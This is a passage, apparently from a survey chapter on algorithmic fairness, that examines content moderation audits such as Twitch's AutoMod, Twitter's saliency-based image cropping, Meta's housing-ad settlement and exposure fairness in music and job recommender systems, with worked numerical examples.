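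The survey can't show how large either effect is. Participants reported removals they disagreed with, and the researchers relied on those descriptions without comparing the posts with the rules. They also say they prioritized the concerns of oppressed groups. A conservative whose post about Covid was removed might accept that it broke the misinformation rule but object to the rule. Answering that objection requires defending the rule itself, and false positive rates can't help because they only measure errors in applying the platform's rules.

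Some wrongful removals start with user reports rather than a model. The TikTok study describes campaigns in which hostile users report sex workers and LGBTQ+ creators to silence them. These campaigns turn the reporting tool, which is meant to protect targets of abuse, into a means of abusing them.

### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch, a live-streaming site, lets each streamer filter the chat with a tool called AutoMod. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it from the outside. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private channels the team had set up. A second bot recorded which messages appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back and why. The team ran the tests between December 2024 and January 2025, mostly with the hate-related filters at their strictest setting.

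AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the harmless ones.

| Dataset | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| Messages written to fool hate-speech detectors | 41% | 41% |
| Machine-written implicit hate | 7% | 2% |
| Real implicit hate | 6% | 3% |
| All | 22% | 16% |

On the second dataset, AutoMod did no better than a filter that flagged messages at random. That test was meant to be difficult, and the 22% total depends on how many messages came from each source, so it is not an estimate of how much hate AutoMod catches in ordinary chats. The first row is stronger evidence, because it counts as hateful only posts that the original annotators had unanimously judged offensive, and AutoMod still missed four in five of them.

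Further tests showed why. The researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur. AutoMod caught all of them. When they disguised sensitive words by changing the spelling or adding punctuation, the share it caught fell from 100% to as little as 4%.

Moderation that relies on particular words also hurts speakers. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when people clearly use them in an empowering way or as terms of endearment. To test whether AutoMod follows this policy, the team chose 20 sensitive words and phrases and had a language model write harmless sentences with them, including educational and empowering ones. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. This shows that the tool doesn't follow Twitch's own policy, but with so few phrases and no real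 users, the test can't measure how often Twitch silences such speech in practice.

A streamer can't fix this with the settings. According to Shukla and colleagues, going above the lowest active level improved performance by only about 1%, and the stricter setting blocked even more of the educational and empowering sentences. A streamer could allow particular words, but that would also let people use them as insults. The audit covered only English text, and the team sent most messages individually, without a surrounding conversation.

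### Whose judgement is the "true" label

Measuring error rates requires correct labels, but people disagree about which posts are hateful, even when they belong to the group concerned. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) examines reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the insulted group have adopted for their own use. Twenty-one Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judged posts containing a slur against their own community, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, never rose above 0.33 on any question. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and researchers usually want about 0.8.

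Some of this disagreement arises because the annotators saw only the text and had to guess who was speaking and to whom. The researchers therefore asked them to judge each post twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming an outsider. They then compared the share of annotators who would report the post with the score from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For the n-word, the two differed on average by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the author was assumed to be Black, and by 0.14 if not. In effect, the tool scores every post as if an outsider wrote it. The pattern was much weaker for the slur against gay people and slightly reversed for the one against women. The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, and other annotators might judge differently.

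More context can't resolve disagreements about what a platform should allow. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan by 16,221 people in the United States. They rated how toxic each comment was and then said whether the site should allow it, remove it, or decide by context. The study compared people who had seen the same comment and adjusted for age, education and politics.

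| Group | Predicted chance of wanting a comment removed |
|---|---|
| Women | 33% |
| Men | 30% |
| Asian respondents | 39% |
| Black respondents | 35% |
| Hispanic respondents | 33% |
| Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents | 33% |
| Other respondents | 31% |

White respondents wanted fewer comments removed than any of the three minority groups did. Differences in perceived toxicity don't fully explain these gaps. Women rated the comments no more toxic than men did, and Asian respondents rated them no more toxic than white respondents did, but women and Asian respondents were more likely to want them removed. Even with a perfect measure of toxicity, a platform would therefore still have to decide how much to tolerate.

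Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from the respondents. For each group of users, they calculated how much lower the average toxicity rating was among the comments left up. With a team that matched the US population, the reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. With a mostly male team modelled on Reddit's moderators, it was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. With all four realistic teams, Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group, and lesbian, gay and bisexual users got a smaller reduction than other users. Representative teams did not solve this, because a small minority is still outvoted when its standards differ from everyone else's.

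The simulation leaves out rules, training and appeals, and the dataset contains an unusually large share of disputed comments. The simulation also covers only one set of claimants, because Chen and Lee measured how much toxicity each team removed from view but not how many comments it removed without good reason.

The labels given to disputed posts can change whether a model meets a fairness criterion, even if the model's decisions stay the same. Suppose members of group A write 1,000 replies, 200 of which use a reclaimed slur that the group accepts but outsiders find hateful.

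| | Replies | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless by both standards | 700 | 35 |
| Harmless to the group, hateful to outsiders | 200 | 140 |
| Hateful by both standards | 100 | 90 |

Under the outsiders' labels, the false positive rate is 35/700, or 5%, and the model misses 70 of 300 hateful replies, or 23.3%. Under the group's own labels, the false positive rate is 175/900, or 19.4%, and the model misses 10% of hateful replies. The first result is a reason for the platform to remove more replies, and the second is a reason to remove fewer. If another group's false positive rate is 5% under either set of labels, the model meets the speakers' criterion under the outsiders' labels and clearly fails it under the group's own.

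The 2019 dialect figures depend on annotators' labels, which may be wrong. If annotators labelled harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, the classifier's real false positive rate was probably higher than 46.3%. Choosing annotators more carefully may not solve this problem. Davidson and colleagues found that a classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. In the eleven-language study, French annotators considered 55% of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful.

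Error rates are still useful, since many posts are hateful or harmless by any reasonable standard. An assessor can compute the rates separately under each serious standard and report the range. A gap that appears under all of them can be attributed to the model rather than to the choice of standard. If it appears under only one, the platform first has to decide and say publicly whose standard its rules follow.

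### Harms that error rates miss

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 workshop where 16 queer participants with backgrounds in AI examined four types of system in small groups. The group considering a model that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media first asked who had defined the term and whose norms the definition reflected. A real case had raised the same issue. *Study*, a University of Michigan news article (Hindi, 2024), recounts that in 2022 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, invited public comments on Instagram's removal of posts that showed two transgender users without shirts.

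The group also pointed out that creators learn to censor themselves when they expect a removal. This self-censorship can make a false positive rate look better. Suppose users write 100 innocent posts about transgender health, of which the model removes 30, and 900 other innocent posts, of which it removes 18. The false positive rate is 48/1,000, or 4.8%. If discouraged users then write only 20 posts about transgender health, the model removes six of those and the same 18 others. The rate drops to 24/920, or 2.6%, although the model has not changed and 80 posts were never written. Similarly, the number of missed attacks on a group falls if its members leave the platform.

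Participants also worried that creators can't find out what triggered a removal or contest the removal. They were also concerned that a removal can cut off income, or cut off young people who have no support at home from others like them.

Another group of participants considered the workers who label hateful content to train these models. Queer annotators may have to read abuse of people like themselves all day, often for low pay and without psychological support. A platform that hires more annotators to catch more abuse may shift some of the harm from its users to the annotators, and neither error rate would measure that harm.

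The workshop is better evidence that these harms are plausible than that they are common. Each group had 30 minutes to analyze a type of system, rather than a real product, with a worksheet that suggested categories of harm. Pranav and colleagues also did not run a technical audit of the same systems for comparison. To find out how widespread self-censorship is, a platform could ask creators what they have stopped posting. It could also compare how much people post after a wrongful removal with how much similar people post when none of their posts are removed. Records of appeals would show how long each group of users waits for a decision and how often its posts are restored, but they leave out everyone who never appealed.

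## Image cropping and advertisement delivery

Twitter used a model to choose which part of a photograph people saw first, and Facebook used a system to choose who saw an advertisement. Both favoured some groups over others. Twitter's researchers described the biased cropping as a representational harm, and the company removed the model. US officials treated the skewed delivery of housing advertisements as discrimination in access to housing, an allocative harm. Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to correct its algorithm's results while keeping the algorithm.

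### How Twitter's model chose a crop

Twitter had to fit users' photographs into previews of different shapes. It used a model that predicted saliency, meaning how strongly each part of a picture attracts people's gaze. The model had learned this from records of where people looked. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe how the system worked:

1. The model laid a grid over the picture and gave each point a saliency score.
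2. If the left and right halves had nearly the same scores, the system cropped around the centre.
3. Otherwise it trimmed either the height or the width, keeping the highest-scoring point in the preview.

In September 2020, users posted pictures of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person and reported that the preview showed the lighter-skinned one. Others complained that previews centred on women's bodies instead of their faces, or that users had no say in the crop. Individual examples can't establish a pattern, so one user tested 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background and found that the model favoured Black faces.

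### What the parity tests found

Yee's team at Twitter used photographs of celebrities to compare Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings, they joined a random picture from one group to a random picture from the other, 10,000 times, and recorded which picture contained the highest-scoring point. Their criterion was demographic parity, or independence, under which each group's pictures should contain that point about half the time.

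The model favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. It favoured white women in 63.5% of their comparisons with Black men. The team measured parity as the ratio of the two shares, 36.5/63.5, or 0.57, where 1 is perfect parity. The margin of error was one percentage point, but it accounts only for the random pairing of these photographs. The smallest group had 213 pictures, so results for other photographs are less certain.

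The racial gap also depended on how the team set up the comparison. When they scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, the model still favoured women, but it favoured Black men over white men, and white women's advantage over Black women shrank. Yee and colleagues suspect that contrast matters, because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. This would also explain the opposite result on a white background. They call the explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity.

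Always using the highest-scoring point made small differences in score matter more. If two faces score 0.80 and 0.79, the system chooses the first every time someone posts the picture. Yee's team calls this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value.

To test the complaint that the model cropped pictures to show women's bodies, the team selected 100 tall pictures of women and 100 of men that were likely to show more than a face. At most three crops per gender missed the head, usually because a badge or a number on a sports shirt had scored higher. This is reasonable evidence that the model did not favor women's bodies. But three misses in 100 are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 8.5%, and the pictures showed celebrities, so they may differ from what most people post.

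### Why parity was not enough

Yee and colleagues argue that even perfect parity would not have solved the main problems. One reason is that the meaning of a crop depends on the picture. Cropping out the darker-skinned of two software engineers conveys something different from cropping out the darker-skinned of two criminals, but a parity test counts both the same way. Viewers also don't know why the model produced a crop, so a preview that centres on a woman's chest because of the number on her shirt can still look like another image that presents women as sexual objects.

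Yee's team also argues that a parity test doesn't account for the user's choice. The test assumes that each picture has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, which a model can find, but the person who posts the picture may want to draw attention to something else. If the model overrides everyone's wishes equally often, parity holds even though everyone has lost control over how they present themselves. The parity ratio doesn't measure this loss of agency, which Yee's team treats as a cause of representational harm and the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues lists as an interpersonal harm.

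The choice of harm affects which remedies look adequate. The table summarises the options that Yee and colleagues considered.

| Option | Risk of disparity when several points score highly | Who decides | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a point at random, favouring salient ones | Reduced | The model | The same picture can get different crops |
| Centre on the average of the salient points | Reduced | The model | The crop may show the gap between two people |
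| Offer the user several salient points | Greatly reduced | The model and the user | None of the points may suit the user |
| Let the user pick any point | None | The user | It takes effort |
| Show the whole picture | None | The user, by choosing what to upload | Very long or wide pictures become tiny |

The first two options might have satisfied a parity test, but neither would have given users any control. Twitter chose something close to the last option. It tested the change in March 2021 and introduced it for all users that May, saying that people are the best judges of how to crop an image.

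Twitter had promised to rely less on the model in October 2020, a month before the team collected its photographs, so the study can't have been the original reason for this decision. The team recommended user studies but didn't measure whether the crops had harmed anyone or whether users preferred the new design. The new design gives control to the person who posts a picture, who may not be the person in it, so someone can still post an insulting crop of a colleague.

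### How an advertisement for everyone reaches one group

Twitter could show a whole photograph, but Facebook can't show every advertisement to every user. Whenever it has space for one, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing advertisements:

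total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a job advertisement bids $1 per click, and Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click on it. Ignoring quality, the advertisement is worth three cents in an auction to reach a man and one cent in an auction to reach a woman. If the best competing advertisement is always worth two cents, the job advertisement is shown to men every time and never to women. Competing advertisements vary in practice, so the actual effect is less extreme, but an auction with a single winner can still exaggerate a modest difference in predictions, much as Twitter's highest-point rule did.

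In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought advertisements on Facebook to see whether such skews occur when the advertiser doesn't ask for them. They first ran identical advertisements with different budgets. The audience was more than 55% men for very low budgets and less than 45% men for high ones. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach, so a skew can arise from prices alone.

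The team then kept the budget and target audience constant and changed the content. An advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, and one for cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women. The picture accounted for most of the difference. To find out whether users' reactions were responsible, the team made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the audience was still about 60% men for the stereotypically masculine pictures and about 45% men for the feminine ones. Since people couldn't see the pictures, the skew almost certainly came from Facebook's automatic analysis of them.

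Job advertisements showed the same pattern. In the most extreme cases, the actual audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. These advertisements all had the same target audience and bidding strategy. The audience for housing advertisements ranged from 51% Black to over 72% Black.

### Separating qualifications from stereotypes

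Facebook could reply that lumber work and supermarket work require different skills, and that its algorithm finds suitable candidates. US employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the necessary qualifications for a job. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by pairing jobs that require similar qualifications but are at employers or in industries with different proportions of women.

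| Job | Mostly men | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men | Instacart, where more than half were women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, where 19% of all employees were women | Netflix, where 35% of technical staff were women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women were 17.9% of sales staff at car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women were 62% of sales staff in jewellery shops) |

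The team ran the two advertisements in each pair at the same time, for the same audience, with neutral words and pictures. Some people were surely better qualified than others, but that affected both advertisements equally. If Facebook showed the Instacart job to a larger share of women than the Domino's job, qualifications could not explain the difference.

The team ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. Facebook showed a statistically significant skew in all nine trials, and the driver and software advertisements followed the existing gender split. Facebook could have blamed the skew on the advertisers' request for people likely to apply, so the team repeated the Facebook trials with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each job.

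LinkedIn showed no significant skew in eight of nine trials. The ninth result, for the sales jobs, was just above the threshold, and the paper describes its direction inconsistently. It may well have been chance, since nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the LinkedIn samples were small. In one trial, women made up 49% of the known audience for Domino's and 54% for Instacart, and the difference was not significant. With samples of that size, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is about nine points or more. In the trials with published breakdowns, LinkedIn also withheld the locations that the team used to infer gender for 31% to 44% of impressions. The audit therefore makes a large skew on LinkedIn unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

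The morally decisive factor in this design is a person's qualifications for the job, so the principle of Fair Equality of Chances requires that equally qualified women and men have the same chance of seeing the advertisement. The team couldn't check that directly because it didn't know who was qualified. Its method can also miss a bias that affects both advertisements equally. If Facebook showed each of the two driver jobs to an audience that was 70% men, the measured gap between the audiences would be zero.

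The design also doesn't take users' interest in a job into account. Predictions of interest may simply reproduce the existing workforce, and people who never see an advertisement can't show that it interests them. These problems would weaken a defence of Facebook on the grounds that more women want to work for Instacart and that people benefit from seeing jobs they are likely to click on. Imana and colleagues think the law may forbid platforms from using such predictions if they skew delivery by gender, although they note that it is unclear whether the law covers platforms.

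### The settlement with Meta

The US government brought a case about housing. On 21 June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and filed a settlement the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing, and the court made no finding of liability. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum at the time according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which works as follows:

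1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any advertisement on its platforms in the past 30 days. It calculates each group's share of all the advertisements this audience saw, called the eligible ratio.
2. While the housing advertisement runs, Meta calculates each group's share of its impressions, or displays. This is the delivery ratio.
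3. The system adds up the differences and halves the total: variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.
4. It then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users to bring the two ratios closer together.

If the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women but the advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Removing this variance would require one display in ten to go to a man instead of a woman. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes with the BISG method. The software that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest group totals, to which Meta adds random noise for privacy. It doesn't receive any individual's recorded gender or estimated race.

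The parties agreed on how many housing advertisements had to stay within each limit.

| Advertisements covered | Limit on variance | Share within the limit for gender | Share within the limit for estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 10% | 90.2% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | 5% | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 10% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 5% | 84.5% | 61.0% |

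This is a version of independence, since only membership of the eligible audience can justify a difference between users. But the eligible ratio is based on impressions instead of people. If 100 women each saw 200 advertisements in the past month and 100 men each saw 100, the eligible ratio is 67% women. Meta would then reach zero variance by giving women two thirds of the displays, even though they are half the audience.

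Guidehouse, a firm that Meta pays, checked compliance every four months using totals that Meta supplied. The U.S. Department of Justice's January 2023 announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, gave 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight. Meta's duties under the settlement applied only during the settlement's term, so unless the court or the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to run the system, though the Fair Housing Act still applies.

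### Whether meeting the target reduced the harm

Imana and colleagues showed in 2025 that Meta could meet the targets without showing housing advertisements to more people. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each gender, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives zero variance, because each gender receives half the impressions. The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta had done this.

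To test the system itself, the team ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a budget of $20. They switched the system on for one copy in each pair by declaring it a housing advertisement. None of the advertisements was about housing, because Meta requires advertisers to declare housing advertisements, so the system would have been on for both copies.

The system reduced variance by race. In all 18 comparisons, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons, so there was less to correct.

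The team didn't know Meta's eligible ratios, so it estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected advertisements, which tends to make those advertisements look accurate. Meta's own estimates of how many people it had matched to the team's lists provide a separate check. They implied an eligible audience that was 43% Black, close to the 42% suggested by the average.

On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people with the correction system on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. One hair product advertisement would have gone disproportionately to Black women without the system. With it on, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons, an example of levelling down. The two copies went to separate audiences, so differences in competition may have affected individual results.

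Whether fewer viewers means more harm depends on what the advertisement offers. Suppose an advertisement for a single flat reaches 600 white and 400 Black people without the system, and 490 white and 390 Black people with it. If every viewer is equally likely to get the flat, the chance that it goes to a Black viewer rises from 40% to 44%, even though fewer Black people see the advertisement. If the advertisement is instead for a mortgage available to any qualified applicant, ten fewer Black people see the opportunity, and nothing offsets that loss. Nobody has published evidence on who found homes or loans as a result of the system, so it is unknown whether the harm fell. The evidence on exposure comes from test advertisements about subjects other than homes or loans.

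Meta voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement's targets didn't cover, but it had less effect there. When the team declared the hair advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they declared it as employment or credit, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the system.

The loss of reach was avoidable. The team also split the $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men and ran a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Housing advertisers couldn't do this themselves, because Meta doesn't let them target people by race or gender. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the same estimates of race as before.

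Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users turn off personalised delivery for housing, job and credit advertisements. This resembles Twitter's solution but would probably achieve less, because users can't see which advertisements they are missing, while someone who posts a photograph can see a bad crop and change it. Turning off personalisation would also leave the skew that comes from prices. Ali and colleagues produced this skew by changing only the budget.

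## Recommender systems: exposure, users and conflicting claims

A music service that recommends ten songs leaves out millions of others, and the song at the top of the list gets more attention than the one at the bottom. Musicians (the providers) want listeners, while listeners (the consumers) want music they enjoy. Giving one musician more attention usually leaves less for another, and it may also make the recommendations worse.

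### Why criteria for classifiers don't fit rankings

A recommender system can't rank every good song first, so an assessor has to judge how it divides a limited amount of attention. Error rates don't describe this division. They are easier to apply to a moderation model, which could in principle leave every innocent post up, because keeping one post doesn't require removing another.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) illustrates the problem with an invented job site. Employers see six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find that person suitable. The site sorts the applicants by relevance, the usual rule because it serves the searcher best. An applicant's exposure is the share of employers who look at the applicant's position in the list, commonly approximated as 1/log₂(1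 + position).

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. The women are about 4% less relevant on average but get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims give the difference as 30%, which doesn't match their weights.)

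Neither independence nor separation would detect this gap if the auditor treated appearing on the page as the decision. All six applicants appear, so the selection rate is 100% for both groups. The nearest equivalent of separation would compare equally relevant applicants, but no two of the six are equally relevant.

The size of the gap depends on the weights, which are only a convention. They fall so slowly that in a list of 100 results, the last eight together would get more attention than the top result. If attention halved with each position instead, the women would get 87.5% less exposure than the men. Singh and Joachims note that a platform can estimate the real weights by experiment. An assessor who has to rely on the formula should at least try a steeper one.

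### Ways to divide exposure

A site doesn't have to show everyone the same order. If it varies the order, an item's exposure is an average over the positions it might occupy:

exposure of item i = Σ P(i is in position j) × v(j),

where v(j) is the share of users who look at position j, and the sum runs over all positions. Singh and Joachims use this definition to find the ranking policy that is most useful to searchers among those that meet a chosen fairness criterion.

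The simplest criterion is equal average exposure for each group. The job site could meet it by listing the men first for half of the employers and the women first for the other half, which gives each group an average of 0.55. This would make the list about 0.6% less useful to employers, if usefulness means relevance weighted by exposure. A better mixture of rankings would reduce the loss to about 0.4%. But the criterion ignores relevance. If the women's relevances were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would still require equal average exposure, and the list would be about a fifth less useful.

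The site could also make each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. Listing the men first for 53% of employers would achieve this, giving the men 0.56 and the women 0.54. Exact proportionality is sometimes impossible. With six applicants and these weights, the group at the top can get at most 1.8 times the exposure of the other group. If one group were four times as relevant, the other would get more than its proportional share even at the bottom of the list.

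Singh and Joachims also consider a criterion that makes clicks proportional to relevance. They model the chance of a click as exposure multiplied by relevance, so a more relevant group gets more clicks even when exposure is equal. If everyone within a group is equally relevant, the criterion amounts to equal exposure.

All of these criteria compare group averages, so the man in first place could still get twice the exposure of the man in third. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, instead compare individuals over many rankings. Their criterion is that each person's total attention should be proportional to their total relevance. Two songs might have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 on a page where the first position gets 80% of the attention and the second gets 20%. Neither order gives a 60–40 split, but putting the more relevant song first two times out of three does:

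(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6.

Biega and colleagues' method tracks the accumulated gap between each item's attention and its relevance. Each time a user requests a ranking, the method reorders the items to reduce these gaps while keeping the quality of that ranking above a set minimum. Their measure of unfairness adds up the gaps across items, so one musician who is 1,000 views short of what their relevance merits counts the same as 1,000 musicians who are each one view short.

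| Criterion | Harm it presupposes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure for each group | A group loses opportunities, and its measured relevance doesn't justify the loss | The relevance scores are suspect, or an injustice produced the difference in relevance |
| Exposure proportional to a group's relevance | A group gets less attention than its relevance warrants | Relevance is a good reason for attention, and the scores are accurate |
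| Attention proportional to each individual's relevance over many rankings | The same people miss out again and again | People depend on the platform for income and appear in many rankings |

The harm in each row is mainly allocative, and a representational harm may need a different standard. People may take the results of an image search for "CEO" as a sample of the world, and Singh and Joachims suggest that the results should then reflect the real distribution. But matching the real share of women among CEOs could still reinforce the belief that executives are men.

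Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention when a ranking is probably biased in a way nobody can confidently correct, or when the items don't answer a query, as in a list of election candidates on an information website.

### When relevance comes from past clicks

Proportional criteria treat relevance as the morally decisive factor. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, describes such a criterion as giving items the exposure they "deserve" based on their relevance. But relevance is a prediction of what users will choose, and they may choose for bad reasons. In the job example, the women's relevance might be 0.03 lower because 3% of employers reject women. Singh and Joachims mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside. Proportional exposure would give women a slightly smaller share of attention because of those employers' prejudice.

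Earlier rankings can also make relevance scores wrong. Suppose the service shows 1,000 people two songs, one in first place and the other in fourth, and half of all listeners would enjoy each song. Everyone sees the first song and 500 people click on it. Only 430 people see the other, and 215 click. A system that treats clicks as relevance would score the first song as 2.3 times as relevant. A perfectly proportional ranking would then give it 2.3 times the exposure, and the next round of clicks would seem to confirm the score.

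Developers can correct for position by dividing each song's clicks by the number of people who saw it, which gives 50% for both. The correction requires good estimates of how many people saw each song, and it doesn't remove the effect of prejudice among those people. It also can't help a song that the service has never shown. An auditor who uses the platform's relevance scores should therefore ask how the platform produced them before accepting that exposure is proportional to relevance.

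### Women in music recommendations

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, interviewed nine musicians about what a fair recommender would do. The seven men and two women ranged from regionally popular to globally known. They mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all nine thought it important to promote music by women, and some wanted women to have half of the recommendations. One argued that "the population of the world is 50% women", but suggested a gradual change because listeners might dislike a sudden one and leave.

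The agreement is striking because the policy would have reduced most participants' exposure. But there were only nine participants, and the interviewers raised gender themselves in follow-up questions. Other musicians might disagree, or might be less generous if a real platform proposed the change.

The team then tested a widely used recommendation method that suggests artists based on the habits of similar listeners. In data from the music site Last.fm, women made up 25.3% of the solo artists people had listened to and 25.4% of those the system recommended. On average, however, the first woman appeared in about eighth place and the first man between first and second. About half of this gap would exist in a random list because there are fewer women. The rest came from the system's tendency to rank women lower, which counting recommendations doesn't show.

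To raise women's exposure, Ferraro and colleagues moved every man down a fixed number of places. They simulated 20 rounds, each time assuming that users listened to all ten recommended artists and retraining the system on the result. Moving men down seven places eventually balanced the positions of the first woman and the first man. It put women's share almost two points above their share of past listening and reduced accuracy by 4.9% on average. Moving men down 20 places put women's share more than six points above but reduced accuracy by 15%. The system needed less correction over time because it began to recommend more women even before the men were moved down.

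This last result depends heavily on the assumption that people listen to whatever the system recommends. If they skipped the unfamiliar artists, the system would learn to stop recommending them. Even the largest shift left women far short of the half that some artists had asked for. Bauer and Ferraro later compared several ways of reducing the imbalance in *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, but again in a simulation.

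Feedback can also disadvantage musicians from smaller countries. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated feedback for several recommendation models and found that most reduced the share of local artists. Over time, the loss was greatest for users in less represented countries such as Finland. Some models kept the average shares of American and local music stable but still failed to match the listening habits of particular countries, a problem that an auditor who checked only the averages would have missed.

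*Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, found that they mentioned gender when they talked about music but rarely connected it with discrimination or fairness. Listeners may not notice unfair treatment, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a music service treats women well.

Exposure is also an imperfect measure of what musicians want. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) uses the example of an artist who hopes to build an audience that will come to concerts and buy merchandise. A service could recommend the artist thousands of times to existing fans, producing a lot of exposure but few new listeners. This problem of construct validity matters most for newcomers, since a superstar already has an audience. Audience growth may take years to observe, but a better short-term measure than exposure might be how often the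 service recommends an artist to people who don't know the music but would probably like it.

### Popularity bias

Recommender systems tend to favour items that are already popular. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) measured this for a model derived from one used by the streaming service Deezer. The Gini coefficient of the model's recommendations was 0.87, on a scale where 0 means every song is recommended equally often and values near 1 mean a few songs get nearly all the recommendations. Songs that were common in the training data got more than their share, and many rare ones got none.

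Researchers often describe this disparity as harmful. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists economic and representational harm to creators, filter bubbles and risks to mental well-being for users, and the marginalisation of minority expression in society. Some of these are plausible, but concentrated recommendations don't establish any of them, and may reflect what most people prefer. An assessor would have to estimate what less popular artists would earn under a different system to show an economic loss. Representational harm would require evidence that the recommendations demean or erase a group, since a song's obscurity may not harm any group.

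Anastasiia Klimashevskaia and colleagues define a recommender system's focus on popular items as popularity bias only if it limits the system's value or harms someone. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) adopts this definition and looks for the bias where a system recommends more popular items than the user's history would suggest. If 30% of the songs a listener plays are hits, a list with 30% hits would not be biased, but one with 60% would be.

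This is a sensible test of whether a service reflects its users' tastes, but it still measures a disparity, and a listener whose list is 60% hits may be happy with it. The test also can't detect harm to providers, because an unknown artist appears in nobody's listening history. A system that matched every listener's past habits exactly would pass while recommending no newcomers.

The same paper observes that researchers have proposed many measures of popularity bias, and that the normative reasons for choosing one "often remain unstated". This makes results hard to compare across studies. One study may penalise a system for recommending hits more often than other songs, while another may accept this if listeners want hits.

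### Consumers and the quality of recommendations

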